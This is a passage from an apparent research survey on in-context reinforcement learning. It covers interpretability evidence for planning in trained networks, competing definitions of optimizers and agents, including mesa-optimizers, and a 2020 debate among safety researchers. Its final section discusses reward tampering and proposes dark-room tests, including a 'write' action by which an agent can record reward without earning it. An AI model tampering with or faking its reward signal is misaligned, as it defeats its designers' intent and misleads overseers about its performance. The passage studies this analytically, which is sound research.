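where C is a constant and ρ is a number below 1. If ρ is 0.9, the first term falls to 12 percent of its initial value after 20 steps and to 0.5 percent after 50. The floor depends on the record and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Further computation therefore helps only until it has extracted what the record contains, and after that the network needs more experience. When Xie and colleagues trained such a network with 16 generated steps per task, its weights again took on the constructed pattern. As in the earlier work, the network only estimated the value of a fixed policy, and the experiments were small.

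*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a network that chooses actions has learned the algorithm behind them. It distils into transformers three algorithms whose internal quantities can be computed exactly: a Bayesian method for choosing informative queries, UCB for bandits, and Q-learning, which learns the value of each action. The distilled transformers matched the original algorithms' actions, internal states and updates much more closely than random transformers did. But random transformers are easy to beat, so this comparison does not show how faithful the copies are.

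The results at longer horizons are more informative because the copy of Q-learning deteriorated more than the other two. This fits a difference in how the algorithms store experience. UCB needs only the number of pulls and the total payout for each arm, which a network can calculate by addition in any order, whereas each Q-learning update depends on values that earlier updates have changed.

### Reading a procedure from choices

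The constructions don't establish which procedure a network carries out when nobody designed it around a particular algorithm. Researchers often describe the possibilities with a distinction from psychology and reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner remembers how well each action has turned out, while a *model-based* learner remembers what leads to what and uses this to work out the best action when it has to choose.

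Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues built some of the first reward-trained networks. They tested for this difference with a two-step task, including in a 2018 paper that compared such networks to the prefrontal cortex. Suppose going left usually leads to place A and sometimes to B, while going right usually leads to B. The agent goes left, ends up in B and receives a reward. A model-free learner credits the action it took and goes left again. A model-based learner concludes that B is good and goes right, which leads there more reliably. The trained network tended to switch sides, like a model-based learner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

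As with the informative arm, a habit could lead to the same choices. If the chances of reaching each place stay the same throughout training, a network can learn to switch after an unusual transition that brings a reward and to stay after one that doesn't. We can tell whether it relies on such a habit only by looking at its internal computations.

### Computing while reading the record

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined a three-layer decision-pretrained transformer in two kinds of maze, a 5-by-5 grid and a branching tree with 127 places. The network received a record of exploration under a fixed policy, then had to choose the best action from a given starting place. Each place had a random code that changed from task to task, so the network had to work out from the record which places were neighbours.

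In the grid, the network usually performed almost perfectly after a single reward in the record. Shown only a roundabout route to the goal, it took a shortcut in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for random moves. Q-learning did worse on the same records, partly because it had no experience of other mazes. In the tree, for example, Q-learning did as well as the network from places visited in the record before the reward, but worse from places visited only afterwards, apparently because the network had learned that paths can be retraced.

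Fang and Rajan first looked for signs of a model-free method. They trained *linear probes*, simple predictors that read a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the value of each place. In the tree, the probes worked only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't enough to guide an agent through the maze. In the grid, they could recover values, but they recovered straight-line distance to the goal even better, so the apparent values may just reflect the layout.

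Fang and Rajan then tested whether the network plans a route when it has to act. If it did, it should draw on the recorded steps along that route, but its decisions depended mainly on steps near the starting place and near the goal. When they blocked attention from the current position to the places in between, the network still chose correctly. They conclude that the procedure was neither standard model-free nor standard model-based learning.

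In the grid task, the researchers think the network pieces together a map from overlapping steps, computes the direction from its current position to the goal, and moves that way. Probes recovered the coordinates and the direction by the second layer. Blocking attention to steps near the start or the goal hurt performance only in the second layer, which suggests that the network compares the two positions there.

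By default, the network moves back towards the root of the tree, which is right at all but six of the 127 places. At those six, which lie on the path from the root to the goal, it has to turn left or right. While processing the record, the network appears to mark the steps on this path, working outwards from the goal. To choose an action, it checks whether its current place belongs to a marked step and, if so, reads the turn from that step. In the last layer, the network needed access only to recorded steps that involved its current place. Its choices got worse if it had access only to unmarked steps.

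In both mazes the network therefore does much of its computation before it has to choose an action, and stores the results alongside the record. The hand-built network for temporal difference learning does something similar when it replaces each recorded reward with an error.

The grid procedure partly resembles Marks's rule in that the agent heads for the place where the reward was, but it first has to work out where that place is. The tree procedure is harder to separate from planning. It connects steps backwards from a goal, which is a standard way to plan, but it does this before the moment of choice, so a test for planning at that moment would miss it. The network seems to plan part of the route in advance, even if it doesn't search for one when it acts.

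Fang and Rajan contrast their result with earlier work that inferred model-based planning from the behaviour of reward-trained networks. The two don't necessarily conflict, because the training methods and tasks differed, and Fang and Rajan accept that other settings may produce more typical model-based strategies. They mainly analysed the best of five trained networks, and only on records it had not collected itself, so their results don't explain how a network explores.

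### Prediction errors in a language model

A language model never trained on learning histories can show similar behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave the openly available Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step task without random transitions. In each of 100 runs, the model played 30 episodes, the first seven with random actions, and it often found the best policy. The smaller 8B version stayed near chance.

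Q-learning described the larger model's choices best, with a misfit score of 2,729. A version that considered only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a rule of repeating frequent actions scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. The gap between the first two scores is fairly small, but it suggests that the larger model took later rewards into account.

To examine the model's internal activity, Demircan and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express that activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error of the fitted Q-learning model. The two therefore share about a third of their variation, so the feature is at most a rough copy of the error. The feature also jumped when rewards or transitions changed unexpectedly.

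The interventions are better evidence. Switching this feature off made the model perform worse and act less like a Q-learner. Switching off the most weakly correlated feature in the same block did not make the model act less like a Q-learner. In a second task, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid better with the true rewards than with random ones. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 clearly reduced its accuracy, while switching off weakly correlated ones had little effect.

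Removing these features does damage, which shows that they matter but not that they carry out the update in the formula. Features that respond to surprise in general might also correlate with the temporal difference error, and removing them might also do damage. A stricter control would remove features that track surprise or reward but not the temporal difference error.

In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of 15 connected points and had to predict the next point. Its features again resembled the error signals of temporal difference learning, this time for a method that predicts which points will come up later. Such signals can therefore be part of ordinary sequence prediction, and finding them doesn't show that a model is trying to get reward.

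### Plans in a Sokoban agent

An example of stronger evidence comes from an agent that learns nothing from one episode to the next. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained on reward to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The puzzles used an 8-by-8 board with four boxes, and the network had no built-in planning algorithm or separate model of the game. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

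The researchers first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. The simplest probes each had only 160 parameters and used the activity at one square, so they probably did not compute the plan themselves.

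The plans developed as several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network began with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans predicted its later actions better.

Finally, they changed the network's plans in puzzles built to have a short and a long route. They altered its activity so that it represented the long route as the plan, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by that route. For comparison, they made equally large changes to the activity in random directions.

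| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Same, random change | Box takes the long route | Same, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, so a high success rate would have been much weaker evidence without that comparison. Bush and colleagues also followed the network through the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could recover its plans well.

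The evidence for evaluation is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions, because it rests mainly on examples of the network abandoning bad routes. The network's internal layout also matches the board square by square, which makes plans easier to find than in most transformers. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

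The same approach would work for a distilled network in the dark room, even though the goal there is hidden and a Sokoban agent sees the whole board. One could look for activity that represents the presumed goal cell, follow it as the record grows, and change it to see whether the agent heads for a different cell. Success would show that the network stores a location, but Marks's rule also requires this. To find out whether the network does more, one could add walls to the room, change the network's representation of which cells connect, and check whether the agent takes a suitable detour.

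## By which definitions is such a network an optimizer or an agent?

Even if researchers knew exactly what a dark-room network computes, they could still disagree about whether to call it an optimizer. Some definitions depend on the computation inside the network. Others depend on what happens to the room, how the network would behave in a different room, or how well we can predict its moves by assuming it has a goal.

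### Search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle well, because the person who designed it did the searching. The training algorithm always meets this definition, because it searches through possible weights, so the question here is whether the network it trains is also an optimizer.

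Nobody has shown that any of the three kinds of network passes this test. A distilled network in the dark room could be following Marks's rule of going back to where the reward was, which doesn't require comparing candidates. The decision-pretrained transformers that Fang and Rajan examined seem to work out part of a route while they read the record, but there is no evidence that they score alternative routes. Reward-trained networks made planner-like choices in the two-step task, but a habit could also produce those choices. The Sokoban agent comes closest, but it doesn't learn from one episode to the next, and the evidence that it evaluates its plans is the weakest part of the case that it passes.

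The definition is also hard to apply. A network that has copied UCB perfectly computes a score for each of ten arms and pulls the arm with the highest score. Read literally, this is a search through ten outputs using an explicit objective. But an image classifier also computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers are in general not optimizers. The best way to separate the two cases may be to require that the score estimate how well an option would turn out, which UCB's score does and a classifier's doesn't. The perfect copy of UCB would then barely qualify, and many people would still hesitate to call ten additions and a comparison a search.

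The definition also doesn't distinguish data fitting from world-directed optimization. It covers learning algorithms that search for parameters, so a regression transformer that actually performs several steps of gradient descent arguably meets it too. Its objective would be the error on the given pairs. A network in the dark room could likewise contain an optimizer that estimates where the goal is, and choose its moves by a fixed rule. It would then be a mesa-optimizer whose objective is to estimate the goal's location accurately rather than to reach it.

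Hubinger and colleagues chose the definition because they were worried about systems that push consistently towards some unsafe objective. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such behavior.

### A planner with the search built in

One recent system meets the definition by design. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) wanted to correct a weakness of distilled networks, which copy the gradual updates of their source algorithms. After finding the goal, a source algorithm may need many more episodes before its policy fully reflects the discovery, and a network that imitates it will repeat the delay.

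They train the transformer on two tasks at once. It still predicts the next action, as in algorithm distillation or decision pretraining. For each recorded action it also predicts the reward, the next observation and the return over the rest of the episode. The total loss is

L = L_imitation + λ L_dynamics,

where λ sets the weight of the second task. When the agent has to move, a search program uses these predictions:

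1. It collects candidate actions from the transformer. In the dark room it simply considers all five.
2. For each candidate, the transformer predicts the reward, the next observation and the remaining return.
3. The program adds each imagined step to a copy of the record and repeats the process from there. After each round it keeps the ten paths with the highest predicted total.
4. The agent makes the first move of the best path. It then plans again from wherever it has actually ended up.

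Suppose the record contains one reward, three cells to the right of the centre and two up, and the agent is back at the centre. An ordinary distilled network may wander, because the learners it was trained to imitate still wandered at that stage. If the transformer correctly predicts where the reward is and how each move changes the coordinates, the planner can simulate a path that reaches the rewarded cell on the fifth move and choose it at once. The predicted remaining return is less reliable for planning. The transformer learns it from what the recorded learners went on to earn, so early in a record the prediction should underestimate what good play could achieve.

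In the dark room, in Key-to-Door and in a version of the dark room with scrambled actions, the methods did better with planning than without it. Results on simulated robot-arm tasks were more mixed. Planning raised algorithm distillation's success rate from 73 to 83 percent in a peg-insertion task, but lowered it slightly in two of the other four tasks. It helped a related hierarchical method in all four tasks where that method had room to improve. With a different source algorithm, which Son and colleagues had not tuned for these tasks, planning made almost no difference. For instance, success at picking up and placing an object went from 17 to 20 percent.

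They also switched the search off but kept the extra training. The network then did about as well as an ordinary one, so the gain came from the search rather than from learning to predict consequences.

The complete system meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it compares possible plans by their predicted return. But Son and colleagues wrote the search loop, and training supplied only the proposals and predictions. The system is therefore an optimizer by design, which is how Hubinger and colleagues describe an older network with a built-in tree search. It would be a mesa-optimizer only if training had produced the search.

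The comparison is weak evidence that ordinary distilled networks don't already search well internally. If they did, an added search should have helped them less. They might still search internally, but with poor predictions or over too few steps.

### Steering without search

A heat-seeking missile follows its target by adjusting its fins in response to its sensors, possibly without comparing two plans. Demski objected that Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes such systems. His essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two kinds. In *selection*, a system tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs the best. In *control*, the system gets only one course of events, and every decision affects the outcome. A chess program does both, since it has one game to win and chooses each move by searching through possible continuations.

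Whether a process counts as selection depends largely on what happens inside it, while whether it counts as control depends on how effective it is from outside. All three kinds of network are controllers when they act, whatever they compute. This holds even in bandit problems, where one pull doesn't change the possible rewards of the next. Demski counts these problems as control because the agent actually receives every reward, including the bad ones.

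Resets make the dark room a mixed case. Within an episode, each move changes which cells the agent can reach next. Between episodes, the room returns to its starting state, so the agent can try one route after another, as in selection. If only the last episode counted, as in one of the training targets discussed in *AMAGO-2*, the agent could try routes in the earlier episodes without affecting its score, and the whole run would look much more like selection, even with the same network and weights.

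How strongly a controller optimizes depends on what one compares it with. Take the agent that reaches a goal five cells away on its fifth move and stays there. Only ten of the 5²⁰ possible sequences of 20 moves do this, so random moves would succeed about once in ten trillion episodes. But if we compare the agent with others that each walk straight to a random cell and stop, one in 81 of those succeeds. Demski regards this dependence on a chosen baseline as typical of control, because the alternatives never happen and somebody has to specify them.

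Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization in terms of the whole system, without first dividing it into agent and environment, so the definition needs no baseline. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances on the way. For example, builders on a construction site are part of such a system, because they will put a wall back if someone removes it overnight.

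For in-context reinforcement learning, the system would be the room, the record and the network together. Laskin and colleagues filled the context in advance with good or bad play, and the network reached near-optimal returns either way, so they measured something like the system's basin. Ma and colleagues found part of the basin's edge with their interrupted bandit, where a long-context transformer performed much worse when interruptions were longer than in training.

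A useful further test would be to move the agent to another cell during an episode, just before it reaches a known goal. A network that navigates by its coordinates should head for the goal from its new position. One that has learned to replay the moves of its last successful episode would end up in the wrong place, even though both networks get the same return when the agent isn't moved.

Flint also describes how easily one can redirect a system. A small change in memory may be enough to redirect a robot with a stored goal, whereas no tiny change will make a ball in a valley roll anywhere but the bottom. In the dark room, changing the coordinates of one reward in the record might be enough to send the agent to a different cell. Whether it stayed there after receiving no reward would depend on how it weighs new evidence against old.

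By this standard, a learning network in its room almost certainly belongs to an optimizing system. The ball in the valley does too, and so does a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent, because the program recovers if someone overwrites its current estimate. The definition therefore also covers some data fitting, where the computer's memory is the part of the world that settles into a target configuration.

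### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a ball rolling into a valley isn't an agent, because it would still roll downhill if the valley's floor became the worst place to be. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent either, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

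Their example is a mouse between two squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now move most of the cheese to the left, or make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. In either case, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that knows about the change and switches sides is an agent. One that always goes right is not, even though both behave identically before the change.

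Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change. They consider the training process the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Similarly, they don't consider a thermostat an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this.

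In-context reinforcement learning complicates this. Kenton and colleagues also describe a version in which somebody repeatedly places the mouse in the grid, and it adapts its decisions to what happened in earlier episodes. After a lasting change in the environment, the mouse has time to respond, and one compares its behaviour once it has settled. A network with fixed weights and a growing record can adapt in the same way. Its full policy π(a | o, C; θ) never changes, but the rule from observations to actions that results from holding the record fixed at the start of an episode differs from one episode to the next.

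So the answer depends on the period over which one looks for adaptation.

Over the context, a network that learns successfully is an agent. Lee and colleagues came close to running this test when they scrambled the actions in the dark room, and their decision-pretrained transformer adapted to scramblings that were not in its training data. The three kinds of network differ here only in how well they adapt and to what. A network trained only on tasks where the goal moves may adapt to a new goal but fail if the action "left" starts to move it right. It would then respond to one kind of change in its actions' consequences but not another, so whether it counts as an agent depends on which changes are tested, although the definition presents agency as a yes or no.

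**Over the training run**, the definition gives different results for the three methods. A reward-trained network acts in the training environment, so its weights would develop differently if left and right had the opposite effects there. A distilled network's weights would also differ, but only because the source algorithm had learned in the altered rooms and left different histories. If someone altered the rooms after recording the histories, distillation would produce the same weights. For a decision-pretrained transformer, most of the adaptation happens in whatever finds the optimal actions for the labels. Applied strictly, the definition therefore counts reward training as an agent. It counts distillation as one only if training includes the source algorithm, and decision pretraining only if training includes the source of the labels.

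Like control, this definition excludes regression. A regression transformer gives different answers for different pairs, but this isn't a response to the effects of its earlier answers, since those answers don't affect its data during use.

This standard is still easy to meet. A two-line rule that repeats an arm after a payout and switches after a failure will adapt when the payouts change. Adaptation shows that behaviour depends on consequences, but not that anything inside the network represents those consequences before the agent acts.

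### Goals as predictions

Some philosophers and engineers don't require a representation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses "motivations" in much the same way, as a model of how an AI's outputs depend on its inputs, without claiming that any part of the AI corresponds to a motivation.

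In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. Their method compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. In one, the system is an agent that mostly takes the best action for some goal and occasionally a random one, and in the other it is "just a device" that maps inputs to outputs. The method gives simpler goals a higher probability in advance, then uses the observed behaviour to decide between the explanations.

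The dark room shows roughly how a goal can shorten a description. Listing 20 moves with five options each takes 46 bits. If we know that the agent takes a shortest route to some cell and stays there, we need about 6.3 bits to name one of the 81 cells and 3.3 to pick one of ten routes, or under 10 bits in total. But "a device that walks to cell 52" is just as short as "an agent that wants to be at cell 52". The goal description becomes shorter only over many tasks, because the device description needs a new cell number for each task, while the single goal of getting reward covers them all.

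Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the method. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour takes one bit to describe, and attributing a goal to it can't make that description shorter. The method also considers only what the system actually does, so a network that always moves to the same cell looks like a capable agent as long as the goal happens to be there.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility, compared with assuming that it acts at random:

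MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(a | x) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here x is the information available at a decision, a is the action, n is the number of possible actions, and the average is over the system's real behaviour π. The candidates π′ are the policies that achieve some level of expected utility and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, they give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and the maximum is reached at the β that best predicts the system's behaviour.

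For example, suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β is log 2, which gives the same probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting the choices with a coin toss would give −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

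The same calculation works for the earlier bandit, whose two arms pay with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Here we treat each pull as a separate decision, with its payout as the utility, and assume the network matches posterior sampling exactly.

- On the first pull, both arms have the same expected payout, so the score is 0 whatever the network does.
- After a failure on arm 1, the network picks arm 2 with probability 0.8, for a score of 0.19.
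- After a success on arm 2, that probability rises to 16/17 and the score to 0.47.

The network becomes more goal-directed as its record grows, even though its weights stay the same. By this measure, goal-directedness is a property of the network together with a particular record, not of the weights alone.

The score also depends heavily on which utility one tests. In the ten-arm task with an eleventh arm that gives no reward but reveals the good arm, a network that pulls the eleventh arm first picks the option with the lowest immediate reward. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their score is just as high for a system that reliably minimizes a utility as for one that maximizes it, and suggest adding a minus sign when the system minimizes. With the sign, the first pull scores −2.40 for immediate reward but +2.40 for total reward over 20 pulls, assuming good play afterwards. These are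 the lowest and highest scores possible with 11 arms. Deliberate exploration therefore looks like the opposite of goal pursuit if the observer considers too short a period.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure of goal-directedness is always 0 for a utility that the system can't affect. A regression transformer therefore scores 0 for a utility that depends only on the true value of y, because its prediction doesn't change y. But it will score highly if the utility is the accuracy of its prediction. The measure distinguishes data fitting from acting on the world only if the user chooses a utility that depends on the world outside the prediction.

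If nobody knows the right utility function, one can take the best score over a class of them. The class has to be narrow enough for that score to be informative, because, as Hubinger and colleagues note, even a brick perfectly maximizes the objective of behaving exactly like that brick.

### The verdicts

The table assumes that each network improves over its record in the task at hand. Most entries are applications of the definitions, not claims by the people who proposed them.

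| Definition | Distilled network | Decision-pretrained transformer | Reward-trained meta-learner | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search with an explicit objective | Not shown, unless designers add a planner | Not shown, unless designers add a planner | Not shown | Arguably, but only to fit the given pairs |
| Demski: control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
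| Flint: part of an optimizing system | Yes, with the room | Yes, with the room | Yes, with the room | Not one that includes anything outside the computer |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts over the context | Yes, to changes like those in training | Yes, to changes like those in training | Yes, to changes like those in training | No |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts over the training run | Only together with the source algorithm | Only together with the source of the labels | Yes | Only in how it lowers its loss |
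| MacDermott and colleagues: goal-directed towards reward | Increasingly, as the record grows | Increasingly, as the record grows | Yes, possibly from the first pull | No |

### The argument of 2020

Several AI safety researchers argued over these distinctions in 2020, after a forum post about the reward-trained networks of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. The post summarized an interview with Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and had worked on the networks. Botvinick said his group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks and was surprised to find that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside it. The post presented this as tentative evidence that training readily produces mesa-optimizers.

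Rohin Shah replied that nobody should have been surprised, because basic theory predicts the result. The best policy in a bandit task has to keep track of past rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find policies that are close to the best, so a trained network will base its choices on past rewards. Shah didn't mind calling this a learned learning algorithm, but thought "conditioning on observations" described it equally well. He saw almost no evidence in the paper that the weights encoded a search, since it reported only how a good policy behaves.

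The post's author answered that the two-step task was designed to detect planning, and that it was hard to imagine a network escaping mazes without something like search. The author also joked about seeing search everywhere. Shah replied, in what was probably his best argument, that if "search" is broad enough to include all quick learning, then any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment could provide evidence for or against that claim.

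Hubinger agreed with Shah that the results weren't new and didn't show anything about the network's internal structure, which Hubinger's definition depends on. This is in some tension with an earlier paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which cited RL² as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms, although RL² had also been judged by its behaviour.

Hubinger argued that such networks must adapt internally because a training algorithm can change the weights in response to an action only after the network has taken it. If choosing a good action requires working something out from what the network has just observed, the network has to work it out itself. The argument doesn't depend on rewards, so it applies equally to predicting text.

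Vladimir Mikulik accepted part of this but not the explanation. He pointed out that one can update the weights after every step, and he would still expect the network to learn how to learn. The weight updates could in principle store anything the network carries from one step to the next, so timing can't be the reason. He thought it more likely that gradient updates are a clumsy way to store facts such as how often each arm has given a reward, while a network's memory can simply keep a count.

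Much of the disagreement between Mikulik and Hubinger came from the word "learning". Mikulik used it for a lasting change, which can't happen within one step. Hubinger used it for any computation that extracts what the network needs from its input, and gave the example of a language model working out from a prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this was learning in the everyday sense, but said it didn't require a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the model. After separating the two meanings, they were left with a real but narrower question about why training favours storing information in memory over storing it in weights.

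Another dispute was about what the networks compute. One commenter proposed that they could produce the bandit results without any optimization by choosing the image with the best recent rewards 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, objected that this rule would perform worse than the best policy and need only a single unit of memory. He cited research suggesting that these networks track the statistics a Bayesian would need. This disagreement is about facts, and experiments can settle it. Chen and colleagues later found that several networks did not treat those statistics exactly as a Bayesian would, but they tested no reward-trained networks, so their results don't settle the question for those.

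Gwern also had a general reason to expect fast learners inside slow ones. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems in which a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy or natural selection, trains a faster inner process that may be misguided. The outer process is tied to real success or failure. On this view, the trained networks are another example of a common pattern. This fits Shah's claim that they were to be expected, but it doesn't make them less important.

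Demski asked why people saw an inner learner in these networks but not in GPT-3, a language model whose predictions also improve as it reads more examples, even though its weights are frozen. He thought it was a mistake to treat an inner learner as more agent-like just because the task involved rewards. Botvinick's group had listed memory as a condition, and GPT-3 carries no hidden state from one word to the next. Demski doubted that this possible difference mattered, because GPT-3 can reconstruct whatever it needs by rereading the text.

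Gwern agreed, since a hidden state only compresses the history, and a large enough network with access to the full history can compute the same thing. Another participant proposed an exception but then withdrew it, because it disappears if the transformer's input includes the random bits behind a player's choice. In the example, the player must choose a secret number, announce a scrambled version that is practically impossible to unscramble, and reveal the number later. A recurrent network can keep the number in its hidden state, but a transformer given only the announcement would have to unscramble it.

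A comment in that discussion suggests a better distinction than memory, namely whether a network influences its own later inputs. The commenter observed that a recurrent network controls its own hidden state, whereas the history is outside GPT-3's control. That is true when the model predicts a document somebody else has written, but in the dark room the history consists largely of the results of the network's own moves. Demski may well be right that the two kinds of network run similar procedures. But by his own notion of control, and by Kenton and colleagues' definition, a model that predicts a finished document belongs with the regression transformer, because its predictions can't change the next line.

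## Does it aim at the reward signal, at a state of the world, or at neither?

Suppose an agent's return in the dark room climbs from 0 to 16 over a few episodes. A reward of 1 enters the agent's context whenever it stands on the goal cell, so aiming at the cell and aiming at the reward would produce the same curve. At least three hypotheses fit it. The *continuation* hypothesis is that the network does what a learner would do next, given the record so far. The *signal* hypothesis is that it chooses actions that raise the reward number in its context. The *state* hypothesis is that it chooses actions that put the agent on the goal cell, and uses the reward number only as evidence of where that cell is.

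None of these requires an explicit goal inside the network. Each is a prediction about what the agent would do if following the learner's habits, increasing the reward and reaching the cell required different actions.

### The case for each hypothesis

Continuation describes distilled networks best, because their training loss depends only on how well they predict a learner's actions. A perfect copy would repeat its source's faults, and some evidence suggests that real copies do. Son and colleagues added a planner because distilled networks can be as slow as their sources to exploit a goal they have already found. Ma and colleagues attributed a weak result in Key-to-Door to a source that had learned the task poorly. A network that aimed at the goal cell or the reward would gain nothing by copying such faults, though it might also play badly because it couldn't do better.

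Networks trained on optimal actions or on reward have no learner's behavior to continue. The closest equivalent is predicting an expert's move for networks trained on optimal actions, and repeating habits that worked during training for networks trained on reward.

The best argument for the signal hypothesis is that all the tasks share the reward signal. The goal cell differs from room to room, but good play leads to rewards of 1 in every room. For a reward-trained meta-learner, training also adjusted the weights to increase the sum of these rewards.

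The state hypothesis has a simple argument in its favour. If the reward depends only on the state of the room, so that r = R(s), then

Σ rₜ = Σ R(sₜ).

An agent that maximizes the left side also maximizes the right side, which ranks states of the room. It prefers some states to others and works to bring about the ones it prefers, and one could say that this is all it takes to have a goal about states. There is also some evidence from inside a network that Fang and Rajan studied in a grid maze. The network seemed to compute the direction from its own position to the goal, so the goal's location guided its next move.

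The equation is correct, but it holds only while the signal and the state agree. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *observed* reward, which the agent receives, from the *intended* reward, which the designers had in mind:

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*).

Sₜ is the state, Θₜ is the reward function's current settings, and Θ* is the settings the designers want. When the settings differ, or when the function receives wrong information about the state, an agent may be unable to maximize both the total reward it receives and the total reward that Θ* would assign to the true states. An agent with a goal about world states would still be disposed to pursue those states in such cases, and playing well in the ordinary room isn't evidence of that disposition.

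A signal-seeker can still have a goal about the world, because the number it seeks is stored in a computer's memory, which is part of the world. The disagreement is about whether an agent's target is the state of the room or the stored number.

### Three changes to the dark room

Suppose an agent has found the goal three cells right of the centre and two up, and now earns 16 in every episode.

In one variant, the experimenters move the reward three cells to the left and two down, so the agent receives 0 when it walks to the old cell. A signal-seeker should leave and search, because the old cell no longer produces 1s. A state-seeker should also leave if its target is the goal cell, wherever that may be, because the 0 is evidence that the goal has moved. If its target is the old cell itself, it should stay. A network that continues its source algorithm's learning should leave at the pace that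 algorithm would. In this room the source algorithm is A3C, which changes its weights gradually, so the network might keep visiting the old cell for many episodes, slightly less reliably each time.

In ordinary training data the goal never moves within a task, so the network never sees a cell stop giving reward. When this happens in a test, the network could behave in a way that fits none of the hypotheses. A fair test would therefore include some training rooms in which the goal moves.

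In another variant, the record shows a 1 on the agent's first visit to the goal and only blanks afterwards, while the experimenters keep counting the real reward. Blanks work better than zeros because the agent could take a zero as a sign that the goal had moved. A state-seeker should keep walking to the cell, earning a real return of 16. A signal-seeker might go back to check, but once it has learned that the blanks are permanent, it has no reason to prefer any cell.

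A learner's behavior would depend on how it handles blank rewards. If it skips the update, its policy stays fixed and it keeps going to the goal cell. If it counts a blank as 0, it gradually stops going there. Suppose it is on the goal with ten moves left and expects a total reward of 10, or 9 after the next move. Without discounting, a blank on that move gives a temporal difference error of 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, so the update makes staying there less likely.

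The last variant adds a sixth action, "write", which leaves the agent where it is and records a reward of 1. Writing on every move gives a recorded return of 20 and a real return of 0, while walking to the goal gives 16 for both. An agent that seeks the reward signal should therefore write, and one that seeks the goal state should walk. A source algorithm with access to this action would probably learn to write, and so would its copy. A copy of a source that never had the action would be unlikely to try it.

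| Change to the room | Continuation | Signal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward moves to another cell | Leaves the old cell at the source's pace | Leaves and searches | Leaves and searches, unless the target is that particular cell |
| Readings go blank after the first 1 | Depends on how the source handled blanks | No preference for the cell once the blanks look permanent | Keeps going to the cell |
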